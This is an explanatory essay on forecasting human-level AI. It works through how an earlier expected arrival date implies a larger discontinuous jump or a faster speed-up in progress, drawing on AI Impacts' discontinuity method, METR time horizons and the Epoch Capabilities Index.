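# How the expected date of human-level AI constrains how abrupt progress must be

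## What is being forecast, and how is a jump measured?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, about as well as they do it. Forecasts usually give either a single date for its arrival or probabilities for a range of dates. For a forecast date to be right, progress must close the gap between today's systems and human level by then. If the date is near and the gap is large, progress must be faster than it has been in the past, through a single large advance, a lasting acceleration, or both.

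How much faster depends on where the human level lies and on how one sizes a departure from past progress.

### Where the human level lies

Forecasters define human-level AI in different ways. Many of them speak of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, treats AGI as a family of related concepts. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, uses the term in its charter for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Surveys of experts tend to ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which can mean machines that carry out most professions as well as a typical person, or machines that beat people at every task. Some forecasting models predict when AI will match the best human professionals in virtually all cognitive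 work, and others predict when it will be able to do all or nearly all of the research needed to improve AI. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, and covers any AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

The difference between "most" and "every" matters because machine abilities do not rise evenly. A system matches people at everything only when its weakest skill reaches the human level, and by then its other skills may be far above that level. For instance, by the time a self-driving car is safe enough for all conditions, it might be much better than any driver at noticing bicycles.

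In chess, the date of human-level play depends on the bar chosen, even though the history of progress is the same. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, under tournament conditions, so someone whose bar was beating the world champion in a match would choose that year. But the weaker player sometimes wins a match, so a stricter judge might wait until a program had a higher rating than any human player. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, a case study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, puts that nine years later, in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902, against 2851 for Kasparov. If the bar is a beginner's level of play, the date is about 1957.

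Forecasts of AI show the same effect on a larger scale. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, while the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. Forecasts have moved since then, but a 69-year gap within one survey shows how misleading it can be to compare dates without comparing the questions behind them. Some of the gap may come from wording alone, since Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of a single definition can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

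Forecasts can also cause confusion because they refer to different stages. A capability may first exist inside its developer, then enter widely used products, and only later measurably affect the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right. The distance to human-level AI is measured to the moment when the capability first exists.

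### Counting a jump in years

In 2018 Katja Grace of AI Impacts began to gather the arguments for expecting a sudden advance near AGI. She thought the debate had changed few minds and hoped a written summary of the evidence would help (Grace 2018, *Will AI see sudden progress?*). The resulting collection, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, defines a discontinuity, or jump, as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from extrapolating past progress. The size of a jump is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress.

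The calculation takes one line:

**jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years elapsed**

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development then takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years.

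Because of that subtraction, catching up to the trend does not count as a jump. If a measure stays flat for a century and then suddenly reaches the level the trend predicted, its jump is zero.

Estimating the past rate of progress takes judgment. The researchers need at least two earlier data points. They choose the stretch of history that seems relevant, decide whether it looks like a straight line or an exponential curve, and take the average progress between its first and last points. The choice of curve can change the answer a good deal. Suppose a measure reads 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years and then 32 a year later. On an exponential trend of one doubling a year, the last step is two doublings, or two years of progress in one year, so the jump is one year. On a straight line through the same early points, the measure had been rising by about 2.3 units a year, so the last step of 24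 units is about ten years of progress in one year, a jump of more than nine years. In ambiguous cases AI Impacts leans towards the exponential reading, which makes jumps in rising curves look smaller. It calls a jump "robust" only if the jump clearly departs from an established trend.

This measure captures a lasting acceleration poorly. The researchers generally keep the old trend after one surprising data point, but after two in a row they accept that a faster period has begun and compare later points with the faster rate. An acceleration may therefore register as one or two jumps at its start and then disappear into the trend. It is better measured as a multiple of the past rate. A threefold speed-up, for example, produces three years of progress at the old rate in each calendar year. Jumps and speed-ups are both abrupt in that progress departs from its past rate, and a forecast can imply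 either.

AI Impacts illustrates its definition with computer chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another on standard hardware and rates them on the Elo scale, on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. The best program's rating climbed fairly steadily for decades. According to AI Impacts, there was a discontinuity in 2007, when the rating rose by as much as it would have in a little over five years at previous rates.

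A later case study, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, assumes a linear trend and reports a four-year jump in 2008. Subtracting the year of progress expected anyway may explain most of the difference in size, since a bit over five years of progress within one year leaves a jump of a bit over four. The case study also shows how a change in the test can inflate a jump. Around the time a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, the association moved some programs to a faster computer with more memory. The average program on its list gained 120 points, roughly the amount by which the Swedish jump exceeded the jump on other rating lists. The new hardware and the better program therefore both seem to have contributed.

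Even so, the chess jump is small by the standards of AI Impacts, which calls a jump "substantial" only at ten years or more and "large" only at a hundred or more. It found no jump of even ten years in the Swedish ratings between 1984 and 2018, although computers overtook the best human players during that period. In other areas of technology, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts ten events with robust jumps of more than a century.

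### Measures that start at zero

The formula gives an infinite jump when a measure has never risen before. For example, the number of Xootr scooters in the world presumably went from zero to one on the day the first one left production. Past progress had been zero per year, so no number of years at that rate would have produced the scooter. AI Impacts leaves such cases out of its count of discontinuities, because every measure that begins at zero must have a first step, and we learn little about the technology from that step. The number of human-level AI systems would also go from zero to one at some moment, even if each system had been only slightly better than the one before.

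When a measure has no history, a broader one usually does. Xootr scooters had no history, for example, but scooters in general did, and the cost of transport has a longer one. For AI, a useful measure is one where existing systems already score above zero and people's score is known.

One argument for expecting an abrupt arrival is that AGI would be a very new kind of thing, so it might start high on some measure that matters to society and that nobody had made progress on before. New technologies do sometimes start high in certain respects. The first aeroplane did not fly far or fast, but it was 40 feet wide. AI Impacts replies that examples of this kind tend to be unimportant, because if a new trait of AGI could revolutionise the economy, it would also affect something people had measured before, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. The group says that a counterexample would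 make it take the argument more seriously. The reply seems right, and it means that the jump can be measured against a real trend, but it leaves open whether the older measure would itself jump.

### Three meanings of "fast"

People who say that AI progress will be fast may mean that it will break with its trend, that the trend itself is steep, or that human-level AI will arrive soon. Any one of these can be true without the others.

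In the earlier example, a measure that had been rising by two units a year jumps from 600 to 800. If the human level is 2,000, the remaining 1,200 units would take 600 years at the old rate, even after such a large jump. If the human level were 604, the measure would have reached it from 600 in two years, without a jump or a steep rise. A measure that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. That is steep by most standards, but if the measure has always grown this way, extrapolation will predict it well.

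The practical consequences differ too. A break with the trend upsets plans based on extrapolation. A steep trend gives planners warning but leaves little time between milestones. A short wait limits preparation whatever the shape of the curve. A forecast date directly specifies only the wait. To draw any conclusion about a break, we also need to know the remaining distance and the past rate of progress.

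### Up to human level, and beyond it

The word "takeoff" has a related ambiguity. It refers to the passage from AI with limited economic effect to AI that transforms the economy or far exceeds people. "Hard takeoff" suggests that this passage is abrupt, but often leaves unclear which part of it is. In a 2020 draft document, *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, separated two hypotheses. The first, "sudden emergence", is a discontinuity leading to AGI. Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* defines it as a sudden jump from mostly inconsequential systems to extremely capable ones. The second, "explosive aftermath", is a discontinuity after AGI. Issawiki's *Explosive aftermath* defines it as extremely rapid improvement to superintelligence once the first highly capable system exists.

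Garfinkel described the sudden version in a 2020 interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris). He called it the "brain in the box" scenario, a term he took from the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this scenario, the world has only narrow AI systems, which do specific jobs and have little effect on the world. Then, over a day or perhaps a month, a single system appears that is about as smart as a person along most dimensions. Garfinkel contrasted this with a "smooth expansion", in which AI systems take on more tasks each year and individual systems become more general. By the time one system can do everything a person can, earlier AI has already transformed the world, and that system may already do most things far better than a person.

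ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, as Sarma and colleagues note. This conflicts with the part of the "brain in the box" picture in which the forerunners of human-level AI have little effect on the world. A jump is still possible, because a system with hundreds of millions of users could be many years short of human level at the past rate of progress.

Either hypothesis could be true without the other. An unexpected breakthrough might produce a human-level system that then improved at an ordinary pace. AI Impacts points out that humans reached human-level intelligence without immediately going on to something far superior, though people usually explain this by the limits of biological hardware. Alternatively, AI might reach human level on trend and then take over the research that improves it, so that each advance made the next one quicker. AI Impacts does not count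 such a feedback loop as a discontinuity in the strict sense, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, although it might look much like one to an observer.

A forecast date for human-level AI marks the end of the emergence and the beginning of any aftermath. The date therefore mainly constrains how sudden the emergence can be, and does not by itself determine how quickly AI would improve afterwards. The two periods can overlap, because AI may be good enough at AI research to speed it up well before it can do everything else that people do. This feedback would then begin during the emergence and help AI reach human level.

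## Why does an earlier date require a larger jump?

An earlier date leaves less time for ordinary progress, so something else must cover more of the distance to human-level AI. How much more depends on the gap, the wait and the speed of progress. The gap, G, is the distance from today's AI to human-level AI, in years of progress at the past rate. T is the number of years until the forecast date. The speed-up, k, is the average rate of progress between now and that date, as a multiple of the past rate. In T calendar years, steady progress covers kT years of the gap, and a jump has to cover the rest:

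**J = G − kT**

If progress keeps its past rate, k is 1 and the jump is the gap minus the wait, G − T. AI Impacts uses the same formula for past jumps, with the measured gain in place of the gap and the years elapsed in place of the wait. The jump can also be calculated from calendar dates, as the number of years between the forecast date and the later trend date, which is when human-level AI would arrive if progress kept its past rate. A forecast twelve years earlier than the trend date therefore needs a twelve-year jump.

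The blog post *For every choice of AGI difficulty* loosely pictures progress as a curve showing its rate over time. The area under the curve is the total progress made, which has to equal the distance to AGI, so a lower curve must run for longer to enclose the same area.

### A thirty-year gap

Researchers have tried to estimate G directly. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson guessed that his subfield had come 5 to 10% of the way to human level in twenty years. At that pace, the full journey would take 200 to 400 years, which left a gap of 180 to 380 years. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates other people's answers in the same way. The answers of about fifteen experts whom Hanson asked informally imply a median of 372 years, counting from 2020. A 2016 survey of machine learning researchers gave 36 years, or 142 among those with at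 least twenty years in their subfield.

These estimates differ by a factor of ten, and they predate today's language models. The 36-year figure gives a trend date of 2056, thirty years after 2026, so thirty years is a convenient gap for an illustration, though not an estimate of the actual gap.

| Forecast date | Jump needed at the past rate | Jump needed at double the past rate | Speed-up needed without a jump |
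|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years away | none | none | 1 (the past rate) |
| 20 years away | 10 years | none | 1.5 |
| 10 years away | 20 years | 10 years | 3 |
| 5 years away | 25 years | 20 years | 6 |

If progress continues at the past rate, each year the date moves closer adds a year's worth of progress to the required jump. If progress runs at double that rate, a jump is needed only when the date is less than fifteen years away, and each year closer then adds two years to it. The jump can't exceed the whole gap, which is thirty years of progress at the past rate, but the speed-up needed to avoid a jump grows without limit as the date gets closer. A date one year away would require either a 29-year jump, with progress otherwise at the past rate, or a thirtyfold speed-up with no jump.

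Faster progress and a jump can together close the gap. Suppose human-level AI is thirty years away at the old rate of progress but arrives in ten. Doubling the rate covers twenty of those thirty years, and a ten-year jump covers the rest. The jump could come early or late, or as several smaller jumps that add up to ten years. Observers who had already accepted the doubled rate as the new trend would count those ten years as only five.

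A date later than the trend date implies a slowdown. Someone who thinks human-level AI is thirty years away at the past rate of progress, but expects it in forty, must expect progress to average three quarters of that rate.

There is now some evidence about k. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent several weeks in 2026 studying internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true multiple could be from 1.3 to 3. With a thirty-year gap and ten years to go, the required jump is 17 years if k is 1.3 and zero if k is 3.

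The estimate has serious caveats. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, and METR warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The figure also describes one company, whereas the formula requires the rate at the leading edge of the whole field, sustained until the forecast date. The technology writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that part of the acceleration visible in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with competitors.

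Some forecasters already estimate how long a step in AI progress will take by dividing the years it would take at the ordinary pace by a speed-up. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI takes over its own development, puts the step from a superhuman AI researcher to a vastly superhuman one at 19 years of ordinary progress. Its central dates for the two are four months apart, which requires an average speed-up of 57. In the forecast, the speed-up rises from 25 to 250 over that period. Almost all the uncertainty in this calculation is in its inputs. The forecast's 80% range for the size of the step, for example, runs from 2.3 to 380 years of ordinary progress.

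### What the formula takes for granted

The formula relies on four assumptions, any of which could be false: the threshold for human-level AI stays fixed, we know how far today's systems have progressed, a single measure can track progress all the way to that threshold, and people agree on how to extrapolate that measure.

Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that as AI masters one challenge after another, from recognising images to passing the bar exam, people discover how much more human-level AI involves, so the goal seems to recede. Suppose it recedes each year by half a year of progress at the past rate. Over ten years, a thirty-year gap then grows by five years, and the jump needed rises from 20 years of progress at that rate to 25. If the goal recedes by a full year of progress every year, progress at the past rate never reaches it.

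AI's present level is uncertain too. A common measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate. Naam compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) with company data on real work. He found that, at an 80% success rate, AI could handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long.

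A factor of 33 to 41 is a little over five doublings. If time horizons double every four months, as METR's original chart indicated, this would add somewhat less than two years of progress to the required jump. Naam argues that horizons on real work are also growing more slowly, in which case it would add more years. The size of the gap also depends on the success rate required. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of such tasks without human help, so by a 50% standard they can handle tasks far longer than 16 minutes.

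A measure of AI progress may also not extend as far as human-level AI. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, which led to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving on work that a computer can check but were weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

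If human-level AI needs good judgment, extrapolating from progress in coding will underestimate the gap. Suppose that three necessary skills are 3, 10 and 40 years from human level at their past rates of progress, and that human-level AI is to arrive in five years. Judging by the nearest skill, no jump is needed. Judging by the middle one, as AI Impacts did when it used the median subfield as its guide, the jump is five years' worth of progress. But AI that can do everything people do also needs the slowest skill, which requires a jump of 35 years' worth. For judgment, there may not even be a past rate from which to calculate the jump.

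Finally, people can disagree about the trend. AI Impacts studied the size of the Royal Navy's largest class of warships from 1637 to 1876. It counted eleven jumps of ten to a hundred years in tonnage and six in displacement when it assumed linear or exponential trends. Neither measure had a jump of more than ten years on a hyperbolic trend, which steepens ever faster. Someone who extrapolates AI progress with a steepening curve will get an earlier trend date and need a smaller jump to reach the same forecast.

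Anthropic's recent progress is open to a similar dispute. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that someone who looks only at the company's public models can argue for a single step up, at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. He thinks the newer, unreleased models rule this out and show a sustained acceleration. Forecasts based on these data depend on which view is right, because a single step raises capabilities once, while a speed-up adds further gains every year.

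Forecasters can misjudge a trend even when they are trying to extrapolate it. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, published figures for where AI would be by the end of 2026 if the trend continued. Todd (2026) judged those figures too slow in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. A trend date based on a rate like his would be too late, which would make the jump required for an earlier date look larger than it is.

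### Why an early arrival need not mean a jump

For a given gap, an earlier date requires a larger jump or a greater speed-up. But the early arrival of human-level AI would not imply that a jump had probably happened, because nobody knows the size of the gap, and an early arrival is also evidence that the gap was short.

*For every choice of AGI difficulty* argues that, for any fixed distance to AGI, gradual change brings an earlier arrival. Stefan Schubert objected in the comments that AGI could arrive tomorrow through a sudden takeoff, but hardly through a gradual one. Another commenter replied that Schubert was comparing two worlds at different distances from AGI, one where people already know enough to build it and one where they don't. The reply is correct about the post's claim, which holds the distance fixed, but a forecaster doesn't know which of those worlds we are in and has to consider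 both.

In a made-up example that ignores speed-ups, the gap is equally likely to be 5, 15 or 30 years. If it is 5 years, the chance that human-level AI arrives within five years is only 50%, because progress may fall a little behind its past rate. If the gap is 15 or 30 years, human-level AI can arrive that soon only through a jump, and the chance is 2% in each case.

Imagine 300 worlds, 100 for each gap. Human-level AI arrives within five years in 54 of them: 50 of the short-gap worlds and 2 from each of the other two groups. Only 4 of those 54 had a jump. Someone who learns only that human-level AI arrived within five years should therefore think a jump about 7% likely and a short gap about 93% likely.

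Early arrival is still some evidence for a jump. Before anyone knew the outcome, the chance of an early arrival through a jump was 4 in 300, or a little over 1%, so learning that AI arrived early makes a jump more than five times as likely as before. A jump remains improbable because short gaps produce early arrivals much more often.

The probability of a jump depends on what someone believed about the gap beforehand. If they gave the five-year gap only a 10% chance and split the rest equally among the longer gaps, an early arrival would imply about a 26% chance that there had been a jump. Someone certain that the gap was at least 15 years would have to conclude that there had been one. People who disagree about whether an early arrival would indicate a jump may therefore disagree about how far away human-level AI is today.

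Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for high-level machine intelligence in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. The expected wait fell from 38 years to 24 in a single year. If the researchers had been right about the gap in 2022 and their expected rate of progress had not changed, AI would have had to jump 13 years ahead of that rate in 2023. They may instead have decided that the gap had been smaller all along, or that progress would be faster from then on. The medians alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

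### What a near forecast has to claim

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has made one of the nearer forecasts. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, two to three years away. In December 2025 he said it was five to ten years away. He has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the technology seriously.

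Suppose we measure the gap in years of progress at the past rate. Two to three years at that rate would close a gap of two to three years, and at double the rate they would close a gap of four to six. If the gap is any longer, his forecast requires a greater speed-up or a jump. Anyone else who forecasts a near date must likewise argue that the gap is short, that progress will speed up, that a jump is coming, or some combination of these.

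In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, an exchange with Tsvi, Abram Demski argues for a short gap by comparing successive language models with stages of schooling. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-1 wrote roughly like an elementary-school pupil in June 2018, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was roughly at graduate level by March 2024, less than six years later. Similar progress would soon take AI past the best people in every field.

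Tsvi replied that these models learn mostly from text people wrote, so their progress could stall within the human range. Demski conceded that this defeated the simple extrapolation. He still expected progress to continue, because developers had twice found new training methods when an old one ran short. They added human ratings of answers in 2022 and practice on problems with checkable solutions in 2024.

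Their deeper disagreement is about what school grades measure. Tsvi thinks that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas that nobody has had yet, and he pointed to then-current models' poor performance on truly novel tasks. If he is right, models can go up the grades quickly while most of the gap remains. Demski answered that AI can start speeding up its own development before it has every human ability, and acquire the missing ones afterwards. His position relies on that speed-up to close the last part of the gap, so it is less purely a short-gap view than the school comparison suggests.

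*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's assumptions about how AGI will develop. The researchers find it plausible that AI will match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks by 2030. They do not expect capabilities to jump relative to the computing power, data and research effort that go into them. But once AI itself does research, research effort could grow so fast that progress looks like a large jump when measured in calendar time.

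Anyone who relies on a speed-up must also say when it starts, because k is an average over the whole period before human-level AI. Closing a thirty-year gap in five years requires progress to average six times its past rate. If progress stays at the past rate for the first two years, it must then average more than nine times that rate to cover the other 28 years of progress in three. When progress accelerates, much of it comes near the end.

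The argument for a jump usually starts from the idea that AI is missing a piece. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear. In one version of the argument, general intelligence rests on a single, fairly simple algorithm. AI Impacts lists some reasons to believe this, including that evolution produced intelligence relatively quickly, but it considers the argument weak because people have invented many simple things and large jumps have still been rare. Shah and colleagues add that when thousands of researchers divide a problem into parts, solving one part tends to leave the others as bottlenecks.

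The plausibility of a jump therefore depends on how many ideas are missing. If many are missing, as Tsvi believes, and each brings a modest advance, a near date is unlikely. A jump becomes plausible if only one or two are missing and the rest of the system already works. Hassabis himself names several unsolved problems, including memory, consistent reasoning and continued learning from experience, which does not fit well with the view that only one piece is missing.

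A forecaster who counts on a jump also needs a separate reason to expect it in the next few years rather than the next few decades. Fast recent progress can support a claim that the gap is short or that the pace is rising, but it is little help in predicting when somebody will find the missing idea that would cause the jump.

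## Does the size of the jump depend on how capability is measured?

Yes, and the differences can be large. Estimating how much ordinary progress remains before human-level AI requires a measure of capability, such as the length of the tasks AI can do, its test scores or the money it earns. These measures have grown at different rates, and some have no obvious human level. The same forecast may therefore require a jump equal to eight months of ordinary progress on one measure and several years on another.

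### How METR measures a time horizon

A single benchmark measures long-run progress poorly because AI soon masters it, and researchers then move to a harder test with a different scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR avoided this problem. METR rates every task by how long it takes a skilled person, which puts very easy and very hard tasks on one scale. The easiest tasks in the original study were 66 small steps of software work that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest included research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

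METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals, who on average have about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, although METR has to rely on estimates for some tasks. An AI model then attempts each task six times. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. It describes how hard a task is for people, and the AI usually works several times faster than they do.

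METR's estimates of models' time horizons have risen steeply. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to locate the model's limit, and it was running out of hard tasks.

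METR extended the range in November by adding longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and deserve some caution.

The doubling time depends on the period and on the choice of tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. Using tasks revised in January 2026, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days on the old tasks. The models were the same, but the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. Since 2019, the doubling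 time on the new tasks was 196 days.

### From two days of work to a year

Suppose that human-level AI means AI with a time horizon of 2,048 hours, about a work-year, and that someone expects it in 12 months. If today's horizon is 16 hours, seven doublings remain. With a doubling time of four months, three of them happen on trend within the year and take the horizon to 128 hours. The other four have to come from a jump that multiplies the horizon by 16.

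In the formula J = G − kT, the gap G is seven doublings of four months each, or 28 months of progress at the past rate. Ordinary progress covers 12 of those months, so the jump is 16 months, which is four doublings, or a 16-fold increase. On a measure that grows exponentially, a jump that sounds enormous as a multiple can equal a fairly short period of progress at the past rate.

| Horizon today | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months on trend | Jump needed | Jump in months of past progress |
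|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 89 days | 17-fold | 7-fold | 8 |
| 16 hours | 4 months | 8-fold | 16-fold | 16 |
| 16 hours | 196 days | 4-fold | 35-fold | 33 |
| 40 hours | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 5-fold | 8 |

A shorter doubling time reduces the jump both because the gap equals fewer months of progress and because a year of ordinary progress covers more doublings. Measured in months, the jump differs by a factor of four between METR's two revised trends, which start in 2019 and 2024. The bottom row uses the November figures and a 40-hour work week.

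The starting point is also uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. With a four-month doubling time, the required jump would be about 23 months from a 5-hour start but only 8 months from a 66-hour start. Revising the tasks also changed the result. With a 16-hour start, the old estimate of 109 days per doubling gives a jump of 13 months, five months more than the new estimate gives, even though no model had improved in between.

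The trend may not last either. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January data, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Developers can quickly increase spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, while it is a small share of their spending on computing power. The post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once that share is sizable. If progress fell to half its past rate, k would be 0.5, and the 16-month jump in the example would become 22 months.

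So far, the slowdown has not appeared in METR's results. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 soon made her forecast look much too conservative. A work-week horizon in November would be near the top of her January range.

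Equal multiples of task length may also not be equal amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, and that outside that range difficulty rises with length at a fairly even rate. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

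This could mean that the older part of the trend overstates AI progress, because models gained several doublings easily. Progress did not slow when the doublings became harder. The horizon took 21 months to grow from 4 minutes to 40, between GPT-4 and o1, and then grew 18-fold in the next 14 months, up to Claude Opus 4.6. Even allowing for noise in the last estimate, the underlying rate of progress seems to have risen more than the growth rate of the horizon.

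### Is a work-year human level?

METR's data don't establish 2,048 hours as the right bar. In the example with a 16-hour start and a four-month doubling time, a bar of one work-month, about 170 hours, would need a jump of less than two months, while a bar of ten work-years would need a jump of 29 months. The second bar is about 120 times the first, but each doubling of the bar adds only four months to the jump, so the jump is less sensitive to the choice of task length than one might expect.

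A harder problem is that no horizon on METR's tasks, however long, might be enough to show human-level AI. METR gives three reasons why even an 8-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. The people it times are new to each task, so an 8-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new contractor than for someone who knows the project. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also have clear goals that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to score.

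A 50% success rate is also a weak standard. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If the same pattern held at 2,048 hours, the AI would always fail at about a third of year-long projects, so it would fall short of human level.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less robust data to examine other kinds of work, such as self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends, but with horizons of different lengths. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A skill with a horizon a thousand times shorter than the one for software would be ten doublings behind, which adds 40 months to the gap at four months per doubling.

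Long tasks still have some merit as a test of general ability. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because people could split them up and work in parallel. A real year-long task is connected work, and early mistakes affect later steps. An AI that could finish such projects would probably have to remember what it had tried, revise its plans and learn as it went, all of which people do and current models do badly. A work-year is therefore a more plausible bar than a work-day. But to measure it in the usual way, METR would have to employ skilled people for a year on each task, so the figure may remain an extrapolation.

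### An index with no human mark

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch assumes that a model's result on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and it estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. Doing well on a hard benchmark raises a model's score more than doing well on an easy one. Because enough models share some benchmarks, old and new models can be placed on one scale even when they have no benchmark in common. The units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature.

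Jaeho Lee reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The best score has been rising in a roughly straight line. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the rise at 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch's version of the score and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 in OpenAI's internal version. At about 15 points a year, the gap in years is the number of remaining points divided by 15.

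There is no agreed score for human-level AI. Suppose again that someone expects human-level AI in 12 months. If human level is 180 points, AI will get there on trend. If it is 200, the gap is 2.3 years and the jump is 1.3 years, and if it is 250, the jump is 4.6 years. The choice between the two growth rates matters much less, changing the jump at 200 points by only about four months.

Giving the tests to people would not be enough to establish a clear human score, because the result would depend on who took them. Most adults would do very badly at research-level mathematics, and a mathematician might do badly at a test of biology or programming. A team of specialists would score much higher than any of its members. Even a clear human score would only show how people compare with AI on the kinds of questions in benchmarks.

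One could use METR's time horizons to set a human-level threshold on the index. If horizons double every 3.6 months while the index rises by 15 points a year, each doubling corresponds to 4.5 points. A work-year horizon, which is 5.7 doublings above a work week, would then correspond to a score of about 192. But this assumes that the two measures keep moving together, and any doubts about whether a work-year horizon is human level also apply to this threshold.

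The index also averages over uneven abilities. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra has a record score of 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. If the points are comparable, the six-point difference between Astra's scores equals about five months of progress.

The rate depends on whose models one follows. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic comes to 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own version of the index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A forecaster who treats Anthropic's recent pace as typical of the field will therefore find a smaller gap in years than one who uses Epoch's trend.

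### Revenue compared with wages

Revenue can reflect abilities that tests miss, because customers pay for work they find useful. It can also be compared with human earnings, since AI might eventually earn something like what people earn if it could do nearly all the work they do.

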